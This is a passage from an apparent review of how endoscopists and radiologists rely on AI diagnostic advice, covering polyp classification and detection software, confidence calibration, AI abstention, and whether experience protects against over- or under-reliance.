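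The gap also varies between analyses. *Computer-assisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps up to 10 mm* (Oleksiw, Taghiakbari and colleagues, 2025) later analysed 313 patients with AI-assisted diagnoses from the same trial. When the endoscopists' diagnoses replaced the laboratory report only for polyps of 5 mm or less, the intervals agreed for 89.5% of patients, much closer to the 91.5% for the AI alone. This analysis included more patients than the original aided group, so the 89.5% is not a direct correction of the 82.1%.

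### Whether the AI is really as accurate as the doctor

The Montreal trial had no group of endoscopists working without AI, so it could not test the first premise. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar, Rex and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Montreal, gives reason to doubt that premise. It included 1,827 polyps of 5 mm or less from routine colonoscopies by 30 endoscopists, 17 of them trainees.

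The software alone recognised 76.1% of the adenomas. Endoscopists recognised 83.8% without its advice and 85.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the aided endoscopists recognised more adenomas than the software, they had apparently overruled many of its wrong labels. They would have recognised fewer adenomas if they had copied the software.

The study was not randomised. Endoscopists used the software when it was available and they wanted it, so they may have used it on different kinds of patients. Sensitivity alone also does not show which was more accurate overall, because software that labels fewer polyps as adenomas misses more of them but usually raises fewer false alarms. Still, the result fits the Como study, in which Rondonotti and colleagues found aided endoscopists slightly more accurate than the software. The Montreal trial had the opposite result.

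The reference standard adds further uncertainty. In *Prospective Comparison of Pathology and Computer-Aided Optical Diagnosis for Polyp Characterization*, three expert endoscopists reviewed images and videos of tiny polyps and all agreed, with high confidence, on 226 of them. The laboratory diagnosis differed from the experts' diagnosis for 23% of these polyps, while the software's diagnosis matched the experts' for 91.2%.

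If the experts were right, studies that rely on laboratory reports underestimate the software's accuracy. But the experts used the same kind of images as the software, so they may have made the same mistakes. The comparison also left out many difficult cases because it included only polyps on which all three experts were confident.

### Extra information and caution

Doctors often know things that the AI does not, as the endoscopists in Como did. In the chest X-ray experiment, the clinical history made radiologists more accurate, but their readings contained useful information even without the history. Among patients with similar AI predictions, radiologists working without AI rated the abnormality as more likely in those who had it.

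Extra information can justify overruling the AI in a particular case, but it makes poor overall results harder to excuse, because a radiologist who has both that information and the AI's prediction should be more accurate than the AI alone. In the experiment, the best possible combination of the two was only slightly better than the AI alone (0.88 compared with 0.85), so the extra information added little to the AI's prediction.

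Doctors may also depart from the advice because some errors are worse than others. The follow-up decisions in the chest X-ray experiment imply that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed abnormality. A radiologist with that view would recommend follow-up when the probability of an abnormality was above one third.

This kind of caution cannot explain Agarwal and colleagues' main result, because they also asked radiologists for probabilities, and the AI did not make those more accurate on average. It could explain more of the result in Montreal, where endoscopists may have diagnosed a serrated lesion because they would rather bring a patient back early than miss a needed follow-up. The trial scored only their diagnoses, so we cannot tell whether this was their reason.

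### When endoscopist and software disagree

The most direct evidence of discarded advice would be how often the endoscopist and the software are each right when they disagree. *Artificial Intelligence and Endoscopist Diagnostic Agreement as a Framework* (Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, 2025) came close to measuring this, using 444 tiny polyps with records of both the software's label and the endoscopist's final diagnosis.

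The endoscopists agreed with the software on 321 polyps and were right about 82.2% of them. They disagreed with it on the other 123 and were right about only 35.0%. That figure alone does not establish that they relied too little on the software, because the researchers did not report how often the software was right about those 123 polyps. If the only choices had been "adenoma" and "not adenoma", the software would have been right about the remaining 65%. But endoscopists could also name other types, so both could be wrong about the same polyp.

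One proposal is to treat disagreement between the endoscopist and the software as a warning. The endoscopist's diagnosis would replace the laboratory report only when it matched the software's label, and the laboratory would examine the other polyps. Matching diagnoses were 82.2% accurate, compared with 74.8% for a separate set of polyps diagnosed without AI, but the rule achieves the higher figure by leaving out the harder polyps. Across all 444 polyps, endoscopists using the software were right about 69% of the time.

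The Montreal hospital has planned a study of 540 patients to test the rule. MedPath's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Versus AI Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists it as not yet recruiting. The study will also measure how well follow-up intervals based on the software's diagnoses and on the endoscopists' diagnoses each agree with those based on laboratory results.

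## The doctor's confidence and the AI's stated confidence

When an endoscopist and the software disagree about a polyp, it seems sensible to follow the judgment with the higher confidence. To do this, the endoscopist has to distinguish between their confidence in their own first judgment, the confidence score on the screen, and their belief about how reliable the software is.

Suppose an endoscopist is 70% sure that a polyp is harmless, and the software labels it an adenoma with 90% confidence. An endoscopist who believes the score will switch to adenoma. One who has seen the software give the same score to many harmless polyps may believe that such labels are right only 60% of the time, and will still judge the polyp harmless. The score affects the decision only by changing what the endoscopist believes about the software. Doctors also form such beliefs without a score, as the endoscopists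 in the polyp video experiment did when they judged GI Genius's confidence from how its labels behaved.

Doctors' confidence in their own judgment is a useful but rough guide to whether they are right. In *White Light, Magnifying Endoscopy, Endocytoscopy, and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis*, a study of whether early bowel cancers had grown deep into the bowel wall, endoscopists were more often right when they were highly confident, especially with AI. But they were still right in 81.5% of their low-confidence diagnoses.

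### What a calibrated score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that labels with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Software is overconfident if it is right less often than its scores imply, and underconfident if it is right more often. The invented figures below show the same software at two hospitals, with 100 labels at each level of confidence.

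| Stated confidence | Correct labels at hospital A | Correct labels at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 52 |
| 80% | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 95 | 78 |

The software is perfectly calibrated at hospital A and overconfident at hospital B. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels at each confidence level. It is zero at hospital A and about 13 percentage points at hospital B.

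A different mix of polyps is enough to cause this. Suppose that 80 of the 100 labels in hospital A's middle row are for ordinary polyps, on which the software is right 90% of the time, and 20 are for flat, pale ones, on which it is right 40% of the time. Then 72 plus 8 labels are correct, or 80%. At hospital B, half the polyps are flat and pale, so only 65% of the labels are correct. Even at hospital A, the software is right on only 40% of the flat, pale polyps. Calibration is an average over many cases, and an endoscopist looking at an unusual polyp can't tell from the score that the average doesn't apply.

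Dehghani, Thijssen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Confidence Calibration in Endoscopic Diagnosis Models*, found this weakness in real polyp classifiers. They used two Dutch image collections, of 1,626 and 1,339 polyps. The method that worked best within a single collection cut calibration error by 49% in the first and 26% in the second, but it did not carry over well to the other collection. When they trained the network on the first collection and tested it on the second, calibration error rose under every method. A simpler method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on separate images. It carried over better, but a single number for all polyps cannot correct scores that are too high for one type of polyp and about right for another.

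Even a well-calibrated confidence score overstates the software's reliability when the doctor disagrees with it. Suppose the software gives 100 labels with 80% confidence, 80 of them are correct, and an endoscopist is right 75% of the time whether or not the software is. The endoscopist will disagree with 20 of the 80 correct labels and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The software is right in 20 of those 35 disagreements, or 57%. The endoscopist should still lean towards the software, but much less than the 80% score suggests.

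### Adding a confidence score to polyp advice

*Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (van der Zander, Roumans and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a calibrated score changes what endoscopists do. Twenty-three endoscopists diagnosed each of 60 polyps without AI. Immediately afterward, they saw the same polyp again with a CADx prediction of "benign" or "premalignant", sometimes with the score, from 0 to 100, and gave a final diagnosis. The advice was mandatory for half the polyps and optional for the rest.

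Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. The endoscopists initially disagreed with the software 501 times and adopted its answer in 183 of those cases (36.5%). The researchers defined appropriate trust as using a correct prediction or disregarding an incorrect one, and found it in 244 of the disagreements (48.7%).

The study's main measure of trust was how willing endoscopists were to follow the software. They followed it less often when they saw a score, except when the score was above 60. They also followed mandatory advice less often than optional advice. Willingness to follow is a poor measure of whether the score helped, because it counts following wrong advice as trust. If the score had led endoscopists to reject only wrong predictions, it would have been valuable but would still have lowered this measure.

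The published totals suggest that endoscopists would have lost more than they gained by following the software less. Twenty-three endoscopists each judged 60 polyps, making 1,380 diagnoses, so the rise in accuracy amounts to about 101 more correct ones. If endoscopists changed their answers only after disagreeing with the software, they switched to the right answer about 142 times and to the wrong one about 41 times. The software would then have been right in about 358 of the 501 disagreements, and endoscopists would have ignored it in 216 of those 358. The paper's conclusion that appropriate trust "was common" seems generous, since always following the software would have been appropriate in about 71% of disagreements.

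The design of the scale may have contributed. A score of 0 meant a benign prediction and 100 a premalignant one, so a score of 5 represented as much confidence as a score of 95. An endoscopist could easily mistake a 5 at a glance for weak advice. Caution would produce the same pattern, because a cautious endoscopist would be more willing to remove a polyp because of a high score than to drop a suspicion because of a low one.

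### Simulated advice on early bowel cancer

In *Evaluating the trust in artificial intelligence by endoscopists for the optical diagnosis*, Thijssen, Schreuder and colleagues (2025) gave 78 endoscopists the harder task of recognising growths that had already become cancer. The results below come from this conference abstract. The full study has since been published as *Evaluating the human-artificial intelligence interaction in optical diagnosis of early colorectal carcinoma* (2026).

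The online test had 50 videos, 14 of them showing cancers. The first 15 videos measured each endoscopist's unaided skill. The endoscopists diagnosed each of the other 35 twice, the second time after seeing an AI diagnosis, which gave 2,730 pairs of diagnoses. The researchers simulated the AI's advice with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the endoscopists did not know it was simulated.

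Accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 73.7%. In 4.7% of all diagnoses, endoscopists dropped a correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong, and in 10.7% they kept a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Thijssen and colleagues call these errors overtrust and undertrust, which match the outcome definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance. As with the 7% bias rate in the pathology experiment, both rates look small because the denominator includes many cases in which the error was impossible.

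Endoscopists who did better on the first 15 videos had less undertrust (a correlation of −0.42), but they weren't necessarily more open to advice. Someone who makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong diagnoses to hold on to, so they would have less undertrust even if they ignored advice just as often.

The advice raised confidence more than accuracy. Correct diagnoses made with high confidence rose by 165, from 1,236 to 1,401, while correct diagnoses overall rose by only about 63. Much of the gain came from endoscopists becoming surer of answers they already had right. That is good only if they did not also become surer of their wrong answers, and the abstract does not report how many wrong diagnoses they made with high confidence.

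Better diagnosis did not lead to better treatment. The share of correct treatment choices went from 67.6% to 66.8%, a change that could be due to chance, while undertreatment fell from 8.8% to 8.5%. The share of remaining choices, presumably overtreatment, rose from 23.6% to 24.7%. The advice had a specificity of 70%, so it raised many false alarms about cancer, which may explain the increase.

### Barrett's oesophagus

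Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet, usually after years of acid reflux, that can develop into cancer. Endoscopists have to find early cancer in tissue that already looks abnormal. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged videos with and without an AI system that laid a heatmap over suspicious areas. The endoscopists rated their confidence from 0 to 9.

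The paper's two headline figures, 16% and 9%, have different denominators. Endoscopists disregarded correct advice and ended up wrong in 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%). By the paper's own counts, they also changed 31 of 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones (4.4%), but the abstract gives this rate as 9%. The 9% is 11 of the 122 decisions that endoscopists changed, and it covers only changes made when the AI was right.

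Roser and colleagues also suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have led to correct decisions in about 16% more cases. That figure leaves out 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. Following the AI every time would still have produced a large net gain of 110 correct decisions, or about 11 percentage points. Endoscopists often could give the researchers no specific reason for ignoring the AI beyond saying that it "did not feel right".

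Endoscopists seem to have gained about as much confidence from changing to a wrong diagnosis as from changing to a correct one. Their average confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when they corrected a wrong diagnosis, and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they gave up a correct one. Only the first rise was statistically significant, but the second was slightly larger and came from just 31 cases.

Doctors' initial confidence was low before both helpful and harmful changes, so it did little to distinguish them. The steadiness of the heatmap was a better guide. It stayed on the screen for more than three seconds without a break in 82.2% of the successful corrections, but in only 37.5% of the harmful changes. In another 45.8% of the harmful changes, it kept appearing and disappearing. Roser and colleagues call this an "alignment of uncertainty" because the AI's output was unsteady on the same cases that left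 the endoscopists unsure. They note that they would need a larger sample to confirm it. If it is confirmed, the AI's advice is least dependable when unsure endoscopists most want help.

The trial also showed endoscopists some of the videos first with AI and then without it. They were less confident the second time but no less accurate. They may have remembered their earlier answers, because there was no gap between the two rounds.

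### How selectively doctors switched

All three experiments recorded a first judgment, so their results can be expressed as the two switching rates. The figures for Barrett's oesophagus are exact counts. The others are estimates from published totals, and the wrong switching rate for early cancer also assumes that the 35 videos had the same share of cancers as the full set.

| Experiment | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Switched when the AI was wrong and they were right |
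|---|---|---|
| Polyp type (van der Zander and colleagues) | about 142 of 358 (40%) | about 41 of 143 (29%) |
| Early bowel cancer (Thijssen and colleagues) | about 190 of 480 (40%) | about 130 of 365 (35%) |
| Barrett's oesophagus (Roser and colleagues) | 86 of 240 (36%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

The estimates assume that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with. In the Barrett's experiment, participants changed their answer in only 16 of 724 such cases, so the assumption is probably close enough.

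When the AI disagreed with their first answer, endoscopists mostly kept that answer, and they followed correct advice only a little more often than wrong advice. Neither their own confidence nor what they could see of the AI's confidence made them very selective about which advice to follow. The AI's advice was correct more often than wrong in these disagreements, so endoscopists would have been right more often if they had switched more.

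In the polyp video experiment, endoscopists switched in 69% of disagreements. The software and tasks differed from those in these three experiments, and the two-week gap before the advice may also have made the endoscopists less attached to their first answers. Endoscopists in these three experiments had no such break, so their low switching rates may exaggerate under-reliance in live colonoscopy.

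### AI that withholds its advice

Software can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low, so the doctor doesn't have to interpret a low score. GI Genius does this with its "no-prediction" message. In their Danish study, Lagström and colleagues considered the rate of these messages high and found no evidence that it depended on the endoscopist's experience.

In a finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues compared an AI that always gave advice with one that sometimes abstained. The 455 participants were members of the public recruited online, not doctors. The abstaining AI withheld advice on two of eight decisions, and the researchers then measured how often people adopted its advice on the last two decisions.

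Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 53.3% with the abstaining AI and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1% with the abstaining AI and 73.4% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have prevented the drop in acceptance otherwise seen among the self-rated experts. The researchers estimate that reduced mental effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of this group's 15-point difference.

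Wolczynski and colleagues expect the result to extend to professionals, because professionals also tend to see themselves as experts. But the experiment only weakly supports applying the result to doctors. It lasted about 15 minutes, and participants counted as experts if they scored high on a short questionnaire. The AI abstained at random rather than when its confidence was low, and all the advice it gave was sound. Accepting more advice therefore could not do harm in the experiment, whereas a doctor who becomes more receptive to an AI will also accept more of its mistakes.

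Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states to treat patients described in written cases. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. For about half the clinicians, the AI withheld its doubtful predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

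The results below cover only the predictions chosen for withholding, of which about 89% were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment for absent conditions | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions removed the extra needless treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% without AI, but the rise in untreated conditions was significant. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the conditions the AI did score may have come to mind more easily. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used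 such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had.

Jabbour and colleagues tested abstention under favourable conditions, because they used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system has to rely on its own confidence, and on unfamiliar cases it may show a wrong prediction with a high score. The task was harder than colonoscopy in one respect, because clinicians saw predictions for other conditions next to the withheld one. A CADx system gives one label per polyp, so "no-prediction" does not appear beside a rival diagnosis. An endoscopist could still mistake "no-prediction" for reassurance and leave an adenoma in place.

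## Whether experience protects against misplaced reliance

A common claim is that novices rely too much on AI advice and experts too little. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were easier to mislead. The claim has three parts that need separate tests: how often each group follows advice, how well each tells good advice from bad, and how much each benefits from it.

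Two doctors can respond to advice in the same way and gain different amounts from it, as an invented example shows. Software classifies 85% of polyps correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. Working alone, a trainee classifies about 65% correctly and an expert about 85%. When the software disagrees with them, both switch to its answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. Over 100 polyps, the trainee corrects about 15 mistakes and abandons about five correct answers, for a net gain of ten. The expert corrects about six mistakes and abandons about six correct answers, for no net gain.

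A larger gain for trainees is therefore not evidence that they use advice better. Experts who follow advice less often are not necessarily under-relying on it, because a doctor who is more accurate than the software has good reason to overrule it more often.

### Radiologists and other physicians with the same advice

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine the same eight chest X-rays. Each participant received a suggested diagnosis with every X-ray, and six of the eight suggestions were accurate. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

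Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI. The other physicians showed no clear preference. The supposed source did not measurably change diagnostic accuracy in either group, so the radiologists' stated distrust did not lead to under-reliance.

The published results imply that radiologists accepted about 90% of the accurate advice and 50% of the inaccurate advice, while the other physicians accepted about 75% and 62%. This only partly fits the common claim, because the less expert group accepted more of the inaccurate advice but also rejected more of the accurate advice and accepted less advice overall.

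Radiologists may simply have been better at reading X-rays. The experiment did not record a diagnosis before showing the advice, so some radiologists who accepted accurate advice may have reached the same diagnosis on their own. The researchers also counted any rejection of inaccurate advice as correct, even if the physician replaced it with another wrong diagnosis.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they accepted both inaccurate suggestions; 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians did. But two cases per person are too few to identify a susceptible doctor. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each inaccurate suggestion, a quarter would accept both by luck and a quarter would reject both, close to the actual 27.5% and 28.3%. So it is unsurprising that neither years of practice nor attitudes to AI predicted who was susceptible.

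### Years of experience and the benefit from AI

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for characteristics that predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They analysed 140 radiologists from the same research programme as Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Their main measure was the average gap, in percentage points, between a radiologist's stated probability of an abnormality and the specialists' probability.

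Individual results ranged from 1.3 points worse with AI to 1.4 points better. The researchers tried to predict each radiologist's result from whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, and had used AI tools before. The half with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09, so the prediction did not identify who would benefit more. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that improved by 0.47 points from one that got worse by 0.36. Given the margins of error, experience could still have a modest effect, but not one that accounts for most of this variation.

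Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. When they used the same patients for both, regression to the mean produced a strong but false link. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists read 30 X-rays without AI, and one happens to make more mistakes. That radiologist will probably have more ordinary luck when reading with AI, and so will appear to benefit more from it.

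The accuracy of the advice mattered far more than the radiologist's characteristics. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points.

These results concern only the third part of the common claim, how much doctors gain from the AI. A radiologist who ignored the AI completely would gain nothing, and neither would one whom it misled as often as it helped.

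### Resistance to wrong advice

Later experiments that recorded a first judgment before showing AI advice come closer to testing the other two parts. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums. They then showed the same photographs with invented AI advice, which was correct for 18 of the 21.

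| Clinical experience | Participants | Correct before and after right advice | Correct before and after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Hedman and colleagues' table shows that wrong AI advice cut the most experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points, the largest fall of any group. This contradicts the paper's statement that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". However, they also had the most correct answers to lose. They lost 36% of those, compared with 51% for the students, so experience may have given them some protection. They also accepted good advice, which removed 55% of their errors, compared with 45% of the students'.

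Overall, participants were about as likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. They corrected a wrong answer in 51% of cases when the AI was right, and gave up a correct answer in 54% of cases when it was wrong. However, the AI gave wrong advice on only three images, which were hard even without that advice. The most experienced group was also small, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result.

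The Barrett's oesophagus experiment by Roser and colleagues fits better with the idea that experts rely too little on AI. When experts had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 16 of 57 cases (28%), less often than non-experts, who switched in 70 of 183 (38%). When experts had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 5 of 18 cases (28%), about as often as non-experts, who did so in 15 of 52 (29%).

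There were only four experts, though, and by the published counts their first diagnoses were right only slightly more often than those of non-experts (71% versus 68%). The experts were consistently more confident, which may explain why they changed their minds less often.

Results from experiments on other tasks are mixed on how well experience protects against misplaced reliance. In mammography, planted errors misled very experienced radiologists less than their less experienced colleagues, although Sánchez notes that experience did not eliminate the effect. In the polyp video experiment, wrong labels appeared to hurt experts' performance more than non-experts'.

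### Trainees and experts in colonoscopy

In an earlier Italian study led by Rondonotti, *Artificial intelligence-assisted optical diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy in clinical practice* (2022), endoscopists used CAD EYE software during live examinations to classify 596 polyps of 5 mm or less in the rectum and sigmoid colon. Experts using the software classified 91.9% of polyps correctly, compared with 82.3% for non-experts. The study defined experts by their training and regular audits in optical diagnosis, not by length of service.

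The two groups still performed differently with help from the same software. But both figures are for aided diagnosis, so they do not show which group gained more or whether non-experts accepted too many wrong labels. The researchers also report that non-experts quickly approached the experts' performance. The non-experts may have learned to read polyps, learned when to believe the software, or both.

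*The Augmented Colonoscopy with Computer-Aided polyp Characterization (AC-CADx) study* (2025) compared trainees who used the GI Genius software during live colonoscopies with experts who later watched recordings of the same polyps without the software's labels. For 223 tiny polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon, diagnoses of "not an adenoma" were correct 90.2% of the time for the aided trainees, 90.3% for the experts and 93.2% for the software alone (the negative predictive value).

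The comparison does not include trainees working without the software, so it cannot show whether the software raised them to expert level. They might have scored nearly as well on their own. The experts also had a disadvantage, because they could not move the camera for a better view. The software scored higher than the trainees who used it, so they may have overruled some correct labels, which would be under-reliance by novices, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

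Trainees' gains from AI vary across other studies. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a pilot study in which CADx raised trainees' negative predictive value from 50.0% to 88.2%, and another study with almost no improvement at any level of experience.

Later evidence suggests that aided diagnosis improves with time. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, followed 30 Montreal endoscopists who diagnosed 2,855 polyps over about four years. With CADx, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 3.4% a month. At that rate, an endoscopist who began at 75% correct would reach about 82% after a year. Without CADx, the odds rose by 1.1% a month, which could be due to chance.

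The margins of error for the two rates overlap. Endoscopists also chose whether to use the software, so those who used it often may have differed from the rest. As in the Italian study, the improvement could come from better judgment of polyps or of the software. Either way, doctors may respond to advice differently after a year than in their first month, and most experiments last only a session or two.

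### How endoscopists describe their reliance

Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. Their paper, *When AI Meets Expertise*, distinguishes three kinds of trust. Performance trust is the belief that the software finds polyps that matter. Process trust is the belief that it fits into endoscopists' work without distracting them too much. Prospective trust is the expectation that future versions will be better, which kept some sceptics using a product they had a low opinion of.

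The researchers also describe three levels of delegation. Under primary delegation, the endoscopist treats an alert as the first evidence of a polyp and responds at once. Under supervisory delegation, the endoscopist leads the search and uses the software to catch missed polyps. Under minimal delegation, the endoscopist ignores the software or turns it off. Nobody in the study relied on the software alone to find polyps.

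Early-career endoscopists relied most on the CADe software and often responded to every alert, even for tiny polyps unlikely to matter. Mid-career endoscopists searched independently and learned which alerts to ignore. Most late-career endoscopists stopped using the software because they found the alerts distracting and saw little benefit, although several tried it again every few months. Two participants did not fit this pattern. One concentrated on research and new techniques, and the other was a full-time researcher who had used CADe only in a research project.

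Thirteen interviews can reveal reasons that an accuracy study would miss. For example, an endoscopist may think the software is accurate and still turn it off because it is tiring to use. The interviews cannot establish how common each pattern is, because the researchers chose the participants deliberately and included only about four from each career stage. They also cannot show whether anyone's reliance was misplaced. A late-career endoscopist who turns the software off may lose little if they do find nearly every adenoma unaided, but may lose a lot if they only believe they do. Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

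Surveys, by contrast, suggest that senior doctors are open to AI. *Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice* (Goh, Chia and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 165 specialists in the Asia-Pacific region and found that the more experienced ones considered AI less risky. In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues, 2026), 84% of endoscopists said they would probably use CADe if it were available. Nearly half of them had more than 15 years of experience, so even if everyone who did not agree was in that group, about 65% of the group would still have been willing.

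The surveys do not refute the interviews, because most endoscopists in the second survey had never used AI in practice. Some may lose their enthusiasm after working with the alerts for a few months. Both surveys probably also attracted people interested in new technology.

### Experience, skill, confidence and familiarity with AI

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nine studies found that experts and non-experts gained about equally from AI advice, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. Five found that experts followed advice less often, and another five found no clear link between expertise and following advice. Two, including the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, found that experts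 were less likely to follow wrong advice.

The studies define expertise in different ways, such as by years of practice, job title or specialist training. These often go together, but they can affect reliance differently. An emergency physician with 20 years of practice may be worse at reading chest X-rays than a radiologist with five.

The best explanation for the conflicting results on who gains is how skilled the doctor is at the task compared with the AI. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that CADx is more accurate than non-expert endoscopists but not more accurate than experts. Non-experts should therefore gain more even if both groups respond to CADx labels the same way, as in the invented example.

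A mammography study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, is more consistent with this than with a simple effect of seniority. With AI, sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior residents. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, a change that could be due to chance. The senior residents gained the most, despite having more training than the juniors and starting at about the same sensitivity.

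The main difficulty for this explanation is Yu and colleagues' finding that unaided skill did not predict benefit from AI. But in their data the AI hardly improved the average radiologist's estimates, so there was little benefit for skill to predict. The participants were also all radiologists, who probably differed less in skill than trainees and experts do. Regression to the mean is a less serious problem in studies like the one from Singapore, because they group doctors by job title rather than unaided score.

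Self-confidence better explains how often doctors follow advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, and one in which more confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. Confidence helps if it matches skill, which it apparently did not among the experts in the Barrett's experiment.

Familiarity with AI did not predict which of the 140 radiologists benefited from AI assistance. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, the two studies of AI knowledge found that it either had no effect on performance or worsened it. General familiarity may be too broad a measure, because an endoscopist can know how AI works without knowing which polyps a particular product gets wrong.

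Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding who should use it. Such a test would need to give each doctor many more cases with wrong advice than the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which gave each doctor two.

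## Reliance on polyp detection alerts

Over-reliance and under-reliance take different forms with CADe than with CADx, because an endoscopist reading a CADx label has already found the polyp, while one using CADe may not know there is anything to judge. When a CADe box appears, the endoscopist can check it at once by looking at the spot, rinsing it or bringing the camera closer. A wrong CADx label is harder to catch because the endoscopist usually has to wait for the laboratory report.

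When the software draws no box on the screen, that is also advice, but it gives the endoscopist nothing to check. The screen looks the same whether the bowel lining is healthy, the software has missed a visible polyp, or a fold is hiding a polyp from the camera.

The benefit of polyp detection software depends on how the endoscopist works with it. In an invented example, a group of patients has 100 adenomas. The endoscopist brings 90 of them into view and notices 72 (80%) without the software. The software draws boxes around 81 (90%) of the adenomas in view. If the endoscopist searches as carefully as before, responds to every correct box, and tends to miss different adenomas than the software does, they will find about 88. If they stop searching and only respond to boxes, they will find 81. If they keep searching and responding to boxes but handle the camera less carefully, so that only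 73 adenomas come into view, they will find about 72, the same number as without the software.

The endoscopist who only waits for the software's alert boxes is relying on it too much. They still find nine more adenomas than they did alone, but seven fewer than they could have found.

### Waiting for boxes and searching less

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy, ten of them novices. They watched 29 short colonoscopy videos and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Seventeen videos showed one polyp each, and the other 12 showed only healthy lining on which the detection system GI Genius had drawn false boxes. Everyone watched the videos once with the boxes and once without, three weeks apart. Some began with the boxes and others without, so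 practice is unlikely to explain the results.

The software drew boxes around polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds, but people took about as long to spot polyps with the boxes (2.90 seconds) as without them (2.97 seconds). They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way. They mistook healthy lining for a polyp more often with the boxes, in a median of six videos compared with four without them.

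Troya and colleagues suggest that participants lost the head start because they had to verify each box. Four of the five polyps that the software took longest to mark were also among the five that participants took longest to find unaided. If people and software tend to miss the same polyps, the gain from combining them will be smaller than in the invented example.

Participants' eyes travelled a median of 249 cm per video without the boxes and 233 cm with them. In the videos without polyps, the distance fell from 369 cm to 330 cm. Troya and colleagues think participants were "presumably waiting for a bounding box to appear". The shorter distance shows that participants searched less widely, but they may not have been waiting. They also looked at the false boxes for about 44% of the time these were on the screen, and eyes travel less while resting on a box.

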